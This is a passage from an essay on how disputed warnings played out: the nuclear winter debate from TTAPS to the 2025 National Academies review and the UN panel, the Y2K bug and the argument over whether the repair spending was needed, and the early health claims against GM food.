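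Many critics went further and called nuclear winter politics disguised as science. The magazine *Reason* listed it with the warnings in Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* and Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* as a misuse of science for political ends. It also compared a publicity campaign before publication to stock-market manipulation. The physicist Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, called Sagan a "propagandizer." Teller argued that too much was uncertain for anyone to know whether a nuclear war would cool the climate, though he did not deny that it might.

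The critics also had political commitments. Teller supported President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles from space. A few physicists and astronomers founded the George C. Marshall Institute in 1984, and it also supported the plan and pressed news organizations to carry favourable views of it. S. Fred Singer, another critic of nuclear winter, had earlier disputed the claim that supersonic aircraft would harm the ozone layer. On the other side, Ehrlich had been predicting environmental disaster since the 1960s. Martin found that nearly everyone in the dispute took the position their record would have suggested.

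Some of the technical criticism was still right, especially that the model left out oceans and assumed a perfectly even cloud. But the two sides disagreed mostly about the burden of proof. TTAPS was meant to show governments that the worst case was possible. The critics asked for the most likely outcome, with strong evidence for it, before anyone changed policy. Sagan replied that damaging the atmosphere was "an experiment that can be performed once, at most." Even with better data and a narrower range of forecasts, people would still have had to decide how much risk justified giving up weapons that many thought kept the peace.

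### The Kuwait forecast

In January 1991 some of the same scientists made a forecast that could be checked within months. The Gulf War was beginning, and Iraqi troops would soon set fire to more than 700 Kuwaiti oil wells. Newspapers reported that Turco and Sagan expected soot from such fires to reach the stratosphere and cause a small nuclear winter, weakening the monsoon and damaging harvests in South Asia. Crutzen expressed similar fears. Ichimasa says the forecast was for summer temperatures of 18 to 36 °F in the Middle East and India, but those numbers make more sense as a drop in temperature (10 to 20 °C).

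Other experts disagreed immediately. Michael MacCracken and colleagues at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, calculated that the smoke would stay up for five days if it rose to two kilometres and nine days if it rose to five. Either time was too short for the smoke to affect the whole world. On 17 January the British Meteorological Office said that the global effect would probably be small, though it expected colder weather downwind of Kuwait and possibly less monsoon rain in Southeast Asia.

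The global effect was very small, mainly because the smoke did not reach the stratosphere. A layer of warm air that often forms over the Gulf held it down. The soot was mixed with sulfates that absorb water, so clouds and rain removed much of it. Brine in the oil turned the smoke from about a quarter of the fires white, and white smoke absorbs less sunlight. The wells were also too far apart for their fires to combine into one strong column of rising air.

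Sagan defended the theory in a letter to *Science* later that year. He wrote that he and Turco had said they could not predict the cooling with certainty, and that temperatures in the region had fallen by an average of 4 °C under the smoke. In 1993 they added that the fires had produced only about one ten-thousandth of the soot expected from a nuclear war. These are fair points about cooling, which few people doubted. But the forecast had failed because the smoke stayed low, and it is also uncertain whether smoke from burning cities would rise high enough. Scattered oil wells are a poor model of a firestorm, so the failure did not refute nuclear winter, but it gave people good reason to be careful when the same scientists said that smoke would rise.

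This was a false alarm, and it was less defensible than the Arctic ozone warning, which rested on measurements. Turco and Sagan had assumed how high smoke would rise from fires that mostly had not started yet. The historian Lawrence Badash concluded that the false alarm did not change the views of either supporters or critics of the nuclear winter claim.

### Did the idea influence leaders?

Governments noticed nuclear winter, but believing in the danger did not commit anyone to Sagan's remedy. Congress held hearings on the subject and ordered the Defense Department to report on it in 1985, then asked for a second report. The department replied that the possible effects on climate only strengthened its existing policy of preventing war through deterrence. Reagan cited nuclear winter as grounds for building missile defences. Reason magazine argued that it justified neutron bombs, which start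 fewer fires, and more civil defence.

The Soviet government officially said that scientists had proved nuclear winter. American intelligence analysts thought Moscow was using the claim as a political tool abroad, and the political scientist Leon Gouré told Congress in 1984 that the idea had not visibly changed Soviet strategy or civil defence. But Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and in a 1988 meeting with Reagan he named Sagan as a major influence on ending the spread of nuclear weapons, according to Smithsonian magazine.

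Gorbachev's remark is the best evidence of influence, but it isn't strong. Leaders choose their words for diplomatic effect, and he had other reasons to want arms cuts, including the cost of the weapons. Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024), in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, found no definitive evidence that the idea had a significant effect on the arms reductions of the late 1980s. The American Institute of Physics suggests that the idea probably influenced some policymakers. But it adds that most people already thought nuclear war too horrible to consider, and that those who thought a war could be won dismissed the science.

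### Why attention fell

By 1994 scientists had almost stopped publishing major studies of nuclear winter. Nobody had refuted it, and the United States and Russia still had thousands of warheads, but the Cold War had ended and people no longer expected a large nuclear war. The idea then lost its most famous advocate when Sagan died in 1996. Ichimasa found that international commissions on nuclear disarmament reported in 1996, 1999 and 2006 without mentioning the effects on climate, so the case for disarmament evidently did not depend on nuclear winter.

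The end of the Cold War can't fully explain governments' lack of interest, because most stayed uninterested after the danger of nuclear war rose again. Scouras and colleagues, who work at a Johns Hopkins laboratory that does much of its research for the US military, suggest three further reasons. Scientists proposed very deep cuts in nuclear arsenals, which most officials thought impractical or dangerous. The uncertainty about nuclear winter gave those officials a respectable reason to wait. And because some of the scientists had campaigned against nuclear weapons, people who disliked their conclusions could dismiss the research as political.

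### The revival and the weapons laboratories

Research revived in 2007 for two main reasons. India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought each other in 1999, so a smaller war seemed possible. Scientists who studied global warming had also built much better climate models. Alan Robock, Toon and colleagues simulated a war in which India and Pakistan exploded 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs over cities. In the simulation, the world cooled by an average of 1.25 °C for years, and rain and snow decreased by 10 percent. By comparison, the real world has warmed by about 1 °C since 1980. The group also simulated a large war between the United States and Russia and found global cooling of 7 to 8 °C. This is an average over land and sea, so it is not directly comparable to the land temperatures in TTAPS.

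In 2014 Michael Mills and colleagues used a more detailed model to simulate an India–Pakistan war that put five million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. They found that temperatures fell by 1.1 °C in the first year and 1.6 °C after five years. The growing season became 10 to 40 days shorter, and ozone over populated areas fell by 20 to 50 percent. Forecasts now included ozone loss again, because soot heats the stratosphere and speeds up the reactions that destroy ozone.

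In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a weapons laboratory, got a very different answer. They used the same war scenario and climate model as Mills but also simulated the fires. In their simulations, less soot rose high enough to last. They found modest climate changes in the first few years and concluded that "none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter effect."

Robock, Toon and a colleague replied that the simulated fire had too little fuel to become a firestorm and was not typical of a dense Indian or Pakistani city. In 2020 Livermore scientists tried to resolve the disagreement by simulating fires with different amounts of fuel. The smoke in their simulations rose higher than in the Los Alamos study and cooled the climate more, but the effects did not last as long as Mills had predicted. Published forecasts for the same war thus range from little lasting change to 1.6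 °C of cooling, mainly because they differ in how much there is to burn and how high the smoke rises.

Newer work has added detail to the later steps. *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer* (Le Page, 2026) describes simulations that Zhihong Zhuo of the University of Quebec in Montreal and colleagues presented in May 2026. The simulations suggested that a small nuclear war in the tropics could damage the ozone layer as much as a larger one between the United States and Russia.

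### Who gains from each answer?

Each side suspects the other of having an interest in the result. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, gives the university scientists' side. A plan to strike first makes little sense if a successful nuclear attack would ruin the attacker's own harvests. Los Alamos and Livermore design nuclear weapons and receive more money when the government wants more of them, so Ross argues that their scientists have a reason to find milder effects. Ross also complains that the laboratory scientists do not work with the university researchers and call them "the nuclear winter community," as if they were a faction.

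Critics on the other side complain that the university scientists want to abolish nuclear weapons and reach findings that help that cause. The scientists' papers often end with a call for disarmament. Some of the money for later studies has come from a Swiss government task force on nuclear disarmament, from Swedish Physicians against Nuclear Weapons and from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on global catastrophic risks. In 2023 Manvendra Dubey of Los Alamos told the National Academies committee that scientists needed to be "very even handed" because their findings affected national security. He added that other countries were less guided by science than the United States. Ross answers that a preference for moderate estimates is itself a bias.

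The results follow scientists' employers and funders less closely than either side suggests. In the 1980s MacCracken, who worked at Livermore, published simulations that agreed with the severe cooling in TTAPS, and he later correctly rejected the Kuwait forecast. The 2020 Livermore study found larger effects than the Los Alamos study. A Defense Department agency helped pay for some early research that supported nuclear winter. Knowing how much fuel a scientist assumed a city contains is therefore more useful than knowing where the scientist works, and researchers could check that assumption by measuring the fuel.

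### The 2025 review and the UN panel

The National Academies published their review in June 2025. The committee judged that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well but know much less about how cities burn, what soot the fires produce and how societies would respond. Uncertainty builds up at each step, so the committee gave no estimate of cooling or deaths for any war. It did no modelling of its own and did not say which group was right.

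The committee also thought many earlier studies had assumed wars that were too large. It recommended four scenarios for future research, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, and suggested that countries would use about half of their weapons rather than all. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reported that, at the launch, committee members asked researchers to pay less attention to extreme cases and more to the "realm of possible outcomes." Smaller arsenals are a good reason for that advice, though a reader might be suspicious of it because the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons laboratories, paid for the review.

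The committee wanted American agencies to pay for several groups to run their models on the same assumptions, which would show where the differences come from. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of a lecture by Toon, says that no federal agency had started such a programme by October 2026 and that nobody has measured the smoke from burning buildings. Some of the uncertainty is unavoidable, since no one can know how a future war would go. But governments have not paid for the smoke measurements, which are much simpler than the aircraft and satellite work they funded to settle the ozone dispute.

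The United Nations is now making its own assessment, its first since 1988. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted to create a panel of 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war on climate, farming, health and society. China was the only nuclear-armed country to vote in favour, and the United States abstained. In Reaching Critical Will's article *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*, disarmament campaigners took opposition from some nuclear-armed states as proof that those states know how terrible the effects would be. A government could also object because it expects campaigners to use the report, whatever its view of the science.

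The panel held a consultation in New York in April 2026 and was still working in November, according to Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026). It must report to the General Assembly in 2027, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, the project page of the UN disarmament office (UNODA). At the launch, deputy chair Tomonaga, an atomic bomb survivor, said the panel hoped to influence nuclear states by showing that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race," according to Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*. That claim is stronger than anything the National Academies found, and if the panel reaches a severe conclusion, critics will be able to quote his stated hope against it.

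## What happened when the Y2K disaster did not come?

The Y2K warning came with a date, whereas nobody can say when evidence will settle the dispute over nuclear winter. When 1 January 2000 arrived, almost all computers around the world handled the new year without failing. That did not settle whether the danger had been real, because governments and companies had already spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs.

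### How the bug worked

In the 1960s and 1970s, computer memory was so expensive that programmers saved space by storing only the last two digits of a year. They wrote 1970 as 70 and assumed that someone would replace their programs long before 2000, but often nobody did.

Suppose a bank's program works out the age of an account by subtracting the year it opened from the current year. For an account opened in 1999, the calculation in 2000 should be:

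2000 − 1999 = 1

With two-digit years it becomes:

00 − 99 = −99

The program calculates the account's age as negative 99 years. If it adds 5 percent simple interest for each year on a balance of $1,000, it takes $4,950 from the customer instead of paying $50. Other programs would stop when they reached an impossible number, or reject a valid credit card because it seemed to have expired in 1900.

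Some of these errors appeared years before 2000. Martyn Thomas, who led the international Y2K work of the consultancy Deloitte & Touche, describes one in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017). In 1992, a 104-year-old woman in Winona, Minnesota, was invited to join a class for four-year-olds because the computer stored her year of birth only as 88.

Programmers had two main ways to repair a program. They could expand every year to four digits, or tell the program to read 00 to 50 as 2000 to 2050 and 51 to 99 as 1951 to 1999. The second method took less memory but only postponed the problem. Either way, they first had to find the dates. Leon Kappelman, who served on several Y2K technical committees, told Slate that some companies stored and processed dates in hundreds of different ways.

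### Two claims under one name

The technical claim about Y2K was that many programs would give wrong answers or stop unless someone repaired them. The public also heard a much larger claim, that electricity, banking and transport would fail at the same time, with each failure causing others. The larger claim does not follow from the technical one, since a water company can print the wrong date on its bills and still supply water.

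The larger claim depended mainly on embedded systems, which are chips inside machines such as lifts, pumps and power-station controls. The world had billions of them, and owners often did not know which ones kept track of the date. Some early tests were alarming. When Chrysler set the clocks at one car plant forward to 31 December 1999, the security system shut down and nobody could get in or out. But Kraft tested 832 controllers in its food factories and found that only about 83 used dates. About three of those, or 4 percent, had a problem.

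Wider testing also gave reassuring results. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, reports that experts in early 1999 expected 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips to fail, but by the end of that year tests pointed to 0.001 percent. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations sponsored and the World Bank funded, reported that a "failure" in such equipment often meant that operators lost some correct information while the service kept running.

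Before those results came in, well-informed people were very unsure. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said in June 1998 that he did not know whether Y2K would be "a bump in the road" or the start of a worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*. In *The Millennium Bug* (1999), the computer security expert Ross Anderson recorded the forecast he had given colleagues at Cambridge University in July 1998. He put the chance of serious national disruption, such as a power cut lasting more than two days, at about 5 percent, lesser failures in parts of the country at 15 percent, trouble spreading from business failures abroad at 60 percent, and no measurable economic damage at 20 percent. He thought the most extreme predictions resembled a sales pitch, but the chance of chaos had helped persuade him in 1996 to buy a secluded country house with a wood stove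 and a well.

Officials did try to separate the real problem from the predictions of catastrophe. In early 1999 the Senate committee wrote that talk of the death of civilization was greatly exaggerated but that the problem was "very real," according to Baptist Press' *Y2K ‘very real,’ more effort needed to avert disruptions*. Stuart Umpleby's *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (2001) reports that by November the US government had good reason to expect few serious disruptions anywhere. Most of the public never heard this. Journalists told Umpleby's colleagues that "good news is no news." Officials had also said that one of their goals was to prevent panic, so people could not tell whether a reassuring statement was honest or meant to keep them calm.

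### What it cost and what failed

The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion on Y2K, including roughly $8.5 billion by federal agencies. The consultancy Gartner put the American total at $150 billion to $225 billion. The research firm IDC estimated that spending worldwide was $320 billion, and the often-repeated worldwide figure of $500 billion came from a Newsweek journalist. All these estimates are rough, and some of the money bought computers that organizations would have replaced a little later anyway.

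The Senate committee listed hundreds of failures from news reports and other sources, though it could not verify each one. About $50 million in payments from Medicare, the American health programme for older people, arrived a day late. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down. The ground station of an American intelligence satellite system failed shortly after midnight Greenwich time. A court in Bari, Italy, accidentally erased its data for 1999, and dialysis machines failed in Egypt. In France, more than 15 percent of small businesses had malfunctions.

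The full number was certainly higher, because organizations had no reason to publicize their mistakes. Thirty-two countries officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had described many there. But few of the failures did much harm. When Y2K managers from governments and large companies met in California in late January 2000, they heard that 80 percent of failures had been insignificant, 16 percent had briefly interrupted a service and 4 percent had interrupted one significantly. The technical claim was therefore true, but the prediction of a general collapse was false, at least for a world that had made the repairs.

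### Did the repairs prevent a disaster?

According to the Co-Intelligence Institute's *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), John Koskinen, who coordinated the American effort for President Clinton, said in January 2000 that the quiet night showed the repairs had worked. The Senate committee agreed that the spending had been necessary. In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) argued that organizations had wasted most of the money. He thought they should have repaired the few systems that could not be allowed to stop and used "fix on failure" for the rest, correcting programs only after they went wrong. Quiggin had made the same case in newspaper columns in 1999, before the outcome was known.

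Quiggin argued that computers failed routinely, so organizations already knew how to cope with bugs, and engineers designed dangerous equipment to fail safely. The gates at a level crossing, for example, drop shut if they lose power. He also expected date errors to be spread over many months, because programs look ahead and many organizations began their 2000 financial year during 1999. Gartner had predicted that 35 percent of failures would occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, Quiggin concluded that the best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was also zero.

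That calculation is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the systems that met their first 2000 dates early were in about the same condition as the rest. Careful organizations may have repaired the early systems first because those would fail first. Anderson gives an example from a bank where he worked in the 1980s. Its new accounting program used two-digit years, so 180-day deposits would have gone wrong 180 days before the new century, then 90-day deposits, and finally ordinary accounts. The bank eventually spent a fortune on repairs. It could not have waited for the first failure because it had altered the program too heavily to simply install a corrected version.

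Quiggin's better evidence is that countries and small firms that did little also fared well. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and a British business group advised travellers to stay away from Italy and Germany around the new year. Nothing serious happened in either country. Millions of small American businesses had also made few preparations. Koskinen's council explained why they had so little trouble by citing surveys in which over 70 percent of companies had already had Y2K glitches before 2000 and fixed them without the public noticing. Quiggin replied that the council was describing a successful case of "fix on failure", in which systems are repaired only after they go wrong.

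#### What the defenders replied

One reply is that patches protected people who had done nothing themselves. The Conversation points out that when suppliers corrected a program, they sent the correction to customers all over the world. The Senate committee's list of failures partly supports this. Merchants who had not installed a free upgrade to their CyberCash payment software charged customers twice, and a small trucking firm in Portland that had skipped an upgrade lost access to its accounts. Other customers with the same software had installed the upgrades, so these failures show fairly directly what the repairs prevented. They also support Quiggin, since a double charge is a nuisance that a bank can reverse.

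Another reply is that late starters learned from early ones. The Cooperation Center reported that repairs to large business programs cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996, and that experts expected the price to pass $4 by 1998, but automated tools cut it to a few pennies. Early starters had also discovered which equipment was safe to ignore. According to Umpleby, only six to eight manufacturers made the control systems that caused most concern in power networks, pipelines and chemical plants, so a country that began late knew which systems to check.

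Quiggin objected that officials had insisted on checking vast numbers of devices, which makes little sense if a short list would have been enough. He also asked why Australia had not waited, as Italy had. Somebody had to test the equipment before anyone could know most of it was safe, so not every country could have waited. But this doesn't justify checking every office machine in late 1999, when the test results were already available.

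The last reply is that the late countries had fewer computers to go wrong. This is plausible for poor countries, but Quiggin called it absurd for Italy and pointed out that countries with older machines should have had more trouble with two-digit dates. Umpleby offers a better explanation for Italy. Multinational companies had been working with Italian utilities and suppliers for some time without telling the government. When the country's new Y2K coordinator called the utilities, they told him, "It's been fixed." Motorola also paid for extra support to keep Italian paging and radio networks running over the new year, according to a January 2000 news report, *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*. If Umpleby is right, much of Italy was prepared even though its government was not, so the country is a poor example of what happens without repairs. However, this explanation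 comes from people who had worked on Y2K and had a reason to prefer it.

#### The evidence from small organizations

These replies explain the utilities better than they explain small firms. The best evidence on small organizations comes from Anderson, who sat on Cambridge University's Y2K committee. The university has more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, which treat patients, run what are effectively hotels and operate particle accelerators. In 1998 each began to list its systems and either test them or ask the supplier about them. Most were fine. Many of the rest needed only a date reset in January, or would print a wrong date that nobody used. Some scientific equipment needed patches or replacement, including medical scanners, several radiation counters and a few alarm systems. Anderson concluded that none of the bugs would have seriously harmed the university's operations,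 even if ignored until 2000.

Anderson published this three weeks before the rollover, when he could still have been proved wrong. But it covers only one university, which did not run a power grid or a bank. Most likely, large organizations needed to repair their critical systems and most small ones could have waited. Quiggin's later essay *Y2K* described each group's experience in similar terms. Programmers in large organizations had seen the work fix plenty of real bugs, while small businesses had mostly dealt with problems as they came up. Nobody knows how much of the $100 billion went to each kind of repair. Kappelman guessed that 80 to 90 percent of it was well spent, but Slate saw no way to check.

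Some waste was obvious. Thomas, who defends the overall effort, says some suppliers forced customers to replace equipment by refusing to certify it, even though they knew it had never contained a clock. One Cambridge department used its Y2K return to ask for a new microwave oven.

Quiggin thinks managers overspent to avoid blame. A manager who argued for waiting could save the employer some money but would be held responsible for any breakdown, perhaps in court. Repairing everything carried almost no risk for the manager, since a quiet January would look like success. People who predicted the end of civilization made this worse by allowing officials to see themselves as the sensible centre and to treat a skeptic such as Quiggin as an extremist on the other side.

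### The comparison nobody made

A fair test would compare organizations that had repaired their software with others that used the same software for the same work but had not repaired it. Researchers would count the failures in each group, record how long each took to fix, and compare the cost of the failures with the cost of repairing everything in advance. They would need separate results for critical systems, because a two-day failure at a power station is much worse than one at a shop. If every power station had made its repairs, researchers could still run an unrepaired copy of the software on an isolated machine, set the clock forward and see what failed.

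Engineers did something very similar before 2000. Stefan Weitz, who worked on Microsoft's internal systems, told IT Brew that his team copied programs into a test environment, moved the clock forward and sent whatever broke to the developers. Records of such tests could have shown what the repairs prevented, but Anderson complained that many organizations had spent heavily and then refused to share their findings.

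The Cooperation Center came closest to comparing countries with an index of Y2K spending in 50 of them, adjusted for how many automated systems each had. The index ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, and the Center found no significant difference in outcomes between early and late starters. These findings appear to support Quiggin strongly but are not conclusive, because repairs became so much cheaper that a country could spend little and still make most of them, and because the information on outcomes came largely from governments that preferred not to report failures.

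Nobody appears to have made the full comparison. Australia's programme cost an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, but the official account of it was 17 pages long and did not weigh costs against benefits. Slate reported in 2009 that no government, private or academic body had investigated whether the American money was well spent. Quiggin's paper is the most thorough critique, but it covers a few countries, relies on published reports, and has no data on individual organizations.

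### From success to hoax

The official bodies closed within three months of the date change. The Senate committee disbanded on 29 February 2000 after issuing a report that praised the effort, and the Cooperation Center planned to close the next day. Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000) reported that Koskinen's council stayed open through March to watch for leap-day problems. Bennett said the spending had been "very much worth it," according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. He wanted the White House to keep its Y2K command centre to defend against hackers.

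On 6 January, the New Zealand columnist Keith Rankin (2000), in *Rankin On Thursday*, was already answering people who said that computer consultants had invented the bug to make money. Most Americans did not yet believe this. Gallup's *Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate* found that, before the date, 37 percent thought major problems were likely in the United States and 70 percent expected them abroad. CBS News' *Poll* measured opinion just after the date, and a YouGov survey of Americans aged 30 and over measured it a generation later.

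| Poll | Date | Favourable to the effort | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 28 December 1999 | Warnings were a necessary precaution: 59% | An unnecessary overreaction: 38% |
| CBS News | 2 January 2000 | Repairs explain the lack of problems: 63% | The problems were never serious: 32% |
| YouGov | January 2024 | A serious problem, effectively managed: 14% | An exaggerated problem that wasted time and resources: 68% |

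The polls asked different questions, and some of the people YouGov surveyed were in kindergarten in 1999. The change is still too large to dismiss, and it seems to have begun early. *The Y2K scare*, a working paper by Quiggin (2004), cited a 2000 survey of 1,750 computer professionals and consumers in which 63 percent called Y2K mostly hype. Quiggin also looked at 160 news stories from October 2003 that mentioned Y2K, and more than 100 treated it either as a baseless scare or as the cause of a temporary boom in equipment sales.

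The preparedness paradox would predict this change in opinion, but people would also have changed their minds if they had learned that Quiggin was right. We can't tell from the polls which explanation is right. They do show that the public credited the repairers at first, but that this judgment did not last.

The repairers had a better reputation among their employers. Slate reported that Y2K gave technology managers more influence within companies and helped Indian software firms win American customers, whom they kept afterwards. Quiggin observed that nobody faced lawsuits or blame for overspending. The people who had predicted the end of the world mostly disappeared from public view.

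Defenders have since tried to restore the public reputation of the repair work. In a 2017 lecture, Thomas attacked the belief that the bug was a myth, and technicians interviewed by IT Brew for the 25th anniversary said the night was quiet because of their work. Most of these defenders worked on the repairs, and they have a good case about large systems. But YouGov's poll came seven years after Thomas's lecture, so the work's reputation has evidently not recovered among most Americans. Quiggin wrote in his anniversary essay that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

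### Did Y2K reduce trust in later warnings?

The Conversation says that people who deny climate change or oppose vaccines often cite Y2K as proof that experts are not to be trusted, but it gives no data. *An echo of Y2K* (Quiggin, 2009) reports that Australian climate skeptics mostly went along with the Y2K warnings until the date passed. One of their think tanks, the Institute of Public Affairs, began citing the episode on 15 January 2000 and was still doing so nine years later. This shows that Y2K became a useful argument for people who already doubted climate science, but not that it persuaded anyone else.

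A survey that asked the same people before and after the date how much they trusted technical warnings would be better evidence, but nobody appears to have published one. YouGov found that more Americans approved than disapproved of how companies and the government had handled Y2K, even though most thought the effort wasteful. People can evidently think a warning was exaggerated without condemning those who gave it.

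The CBS News poll hints at a different effect, in which people approve of a warning but still worry less about the danger afterwards, at least for a few days. Officials had also warned of terrorist attacks over the new year, and none came in the United States. Afterwards 79 percent of Americans called the government's precautions appropriate, but the share who expected terrorism to increase in the new century had fallen from 69 percent in mid-December to 45 percent. The warning was about terrorism rather than technology, and relief after a tense holiday could explain the drop. Experiments and field studies of repeated warnings test the crying-wolf effect more directly.

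Programmers, at least, have taken the next such date seriously. Older versions of the Unix operating system count the seconds since 1 January 1970, and in 2038 the count will grow too large for them to store. The Senate committee predicted in 2000 that the publicity around Y2K would make such dates less likely to catch anyone by surprise. The Conversation reports that the people who maintain Unix systems know about the problem and expect to replace most of the affected systems in time.

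## What happened when scientists rejected the health claims against GM food?

Opponents of genetically modified (GM) food have warned since the 1990s that eating it could damage people's health. Large scientific reviews have since found no sign that approved GM foods are more dangerous than ordinary ones. People in the Americas have eaten these foods for decades, so opponents cannot argue that precautions prevented the harm, as people still can about Y2K repairs. Yet the movement kept GM crops out of nearly all of Europe's fields, and the restrictions have remained after the health claim lost its scientific support.

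### Four objections

A breeder crosses two plants, mixing thousands of genes, and keeps the offspring with useful traits, while a genetic engineer inserts one or a few chosen genes, often from another species. Most GM crops are insect-resistant, herbicide-tolerant or both. Insect-resistant Bt crops carry a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and make a protein that kills certain insects. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller such as glyphosate, the active ingredient of Roundup, so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. Farmers in 26 countries grew GM crops on 192 million hectares in 2018 (Quemada, 2022, *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops*).

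People object to these crops for different reasons, and different evidence bears on each.

| Objection | What could test it |
|---|---|
| The food harms people who eat it | Feeding trials and health records |
| The crops harm wildlife | Field trials |
| A few companies gain control of seed | Evidence about patents, prices and farmers' choices |
| Moving genes between species is unnatural or wrong | No experiment |

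The large reviews rejected only the claim about health.

### Potatoes, butterflies and rats

In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Scotland, said on British television that GM potatoes had stunted rats' growth and weakened their immune systems. The potatoes carried a snowdrop gene for a lectin, a protein that protects plants against insects and worms. The institute suspended Pusztai, banned him from speaking publicly and did not renew his contract, as *Science, safety, and trust* recounts.

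*The Lancet* published part of the work in 1999. Pusztai and his colleague Stanley Ewen had fed some rats GM potatoes, others ordinary potatoes, and others ordinary potatoes with the lectin added. This was a sensible way to separate the effects of the lectin from those of the genetic engineering. The lectin thickened the stomach lining whether or not the potatoes were GM. But part of the small intestine grew only in the rats that ate GM potatoes, and they suspected that inserting the gene had caused this.

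Each group had only six rats, which ate the diet for ten days. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, had already examined the unpublished data and judged the experiments badly designed. The GM potatoes also differed from the ordinary ones in nutrient content, and this difference could have affected the rats' intestines. No company ever sold these potatoes, so even a sound result would have shown a problem with one experimental plant, not with food in the shops.

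The monarch butterfly study concerned wildlife. In 1999 John Losey and colleagues at Cornell University dusted milkweed, the only plant that monarch caterpillars eat, with pollen from Bt maize. After four days 44 percent of the caterpillars had died, while all those on leaves with ordinary pollen survived. The result was plausible because the Bt protein is meant to kill caterpillars, but it did not show how much pollen wild monarchs would eat. In 2001 American and Canadian researchers concluded from measurements in maize fields that the main varieties posed a negligible risk. One variety was much more toxic, and its maker was already withdrawing it.

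The EU's food safety authority, EFSA, still recommends keeping Bt maize 20 metres from protected habitats to limit exposure to pollen, although its *Scientific assessment of the 2024 post‐market environmental monitoring report* calls the risk to butterflies and moths "largely hypothetical." Herbicide-tolerant crops may have hurt monarchs more, because farmers who spray glyphosate kill the milkweed in their fields. John Pleasants and Karen Oberhauser estimated that the American Midwest lost 58 percent of its milkweed between 1999 and 2010, though scientists disagree about how much this contributed to the monarch's decline.

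The most famous health study appeared in September 2012, with photographs of rats with large tumours. Gilles-Éric Séralini's group at the University of Caen had followed 200 rats for two years. *Republished study* (Séralini, Clair and colleagues, 2014) describes ten groups of ten rats for each sex. Three groups ate different amounts of NK603, a herbicide-tolerant maize, three ate the same maize sprayed with Roundup, three drank water containing Roundup, and one was the control. The scientists reported earlier deaths, liver and kidney damage, and more tumours among the treated rats.

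Ten rats per group is too few to support the claim about tumours. Five of the ten female control rats developed mammary tumours, compared with seven, seven and eight in the three female groups that ate unsprayed GM maize. Suppose the maize had no effect, and 12 of the 20 rats in the control group and one GM group were going to develop tumours anyway. Chance would put seven or more of those 12 in the GM group about a third of the time. Sprague-Dawley rats, the strain used, also often develop such tumours without any treatment.

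Séralini's group replied that they had designed their study to look for long-term poisoning, not cancer. They added that they had used the same strain of rat as Monsanto, the maize's developer, and had analysed as many rats per group as the company did in its 90-day trial. This is a fair criticism of Monsanto's trial, but it does not make the tumour finding reliable. Ten rats per group may be enough to detect a large change in blood chemistry after three months, but not a modest increase in a disease that half the control rats get.

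*A Closer Look at GE Corn Findings* (Nicole, 2012) reports that the group also required journalists who wanted an early copy of the study to agree not to contact outside experts before publication. EFSA then judged the study's design and statistics too poor for use in safety assessment. The journal retracted the paper in 2013. Its editors found no fraud but said that "no definitive conclusions can be reached" from so few animals, according to *Post retraction citations in context*. In *Conflicts of interests, confidentiality and censorship in health risk assessment*, the French group blamed the retraction on conflicts of interest. Another journal reprinted the study in 2014, with a note that republication implied no judgment of its content.

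The European Commission paid for a better test. In *Lack of adverse effects in subchronic and chronic toxicity/carcinogenicity studies* (2019), Steinberg, van der Voet and colleagues reported feeding rats the same type of maize for two years. They used a strain less prone to tumours, with at least 40 rats of each sex in a group, and found no adverse effects. The trial did not test the weedkiller Roundup in drinking water, so it is stronger evidence against Séralini's claim about the maize than against his claim about Roundup.

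### What the reviews concluded, and who disagrees

The National Academies were much more definite about GM food in 2016 than about nuclear winter in 2025. Their committee considered more than 900 publications and found no substantiated evidence that foods from GM crops were less safe than foods from conventional ones. It also compared disease records from the United States and Canada, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with those from Britain and western Europe, where people had eaten very little. Patterns of cancer, kidney disease, obesity and food allergies did not differ in ways that GM food could explain. The comparison could have missed a small effect, because the populations differ in many other ways, but it would probably have revealed a large one.

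Quemada lists the Royal Society, the World Health Organization and the American Medical Association among the bodies that consider approved GM food safe. Most individual scientists agree. In a 2015 Pew Research Center report, 88 percent of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science said GM food was safe to eat, compared with 37 percent of American adults.

Some scientists deny that a consensus exists. In 2015 Angelika Hilbeck and colleagues published a statement to that effect with about 300 signatures. Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts University counted 26 animal studies that reported harm or raised doubts. Critics also object that companies ran or paid for most of the safety studies. *Strategic science translation in emerging science* cites a review that found developers had often tested herbicide-tolerant soybeans without spraying them. This is a weakness because the soybeans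 people eat usually come from sprayed fields.

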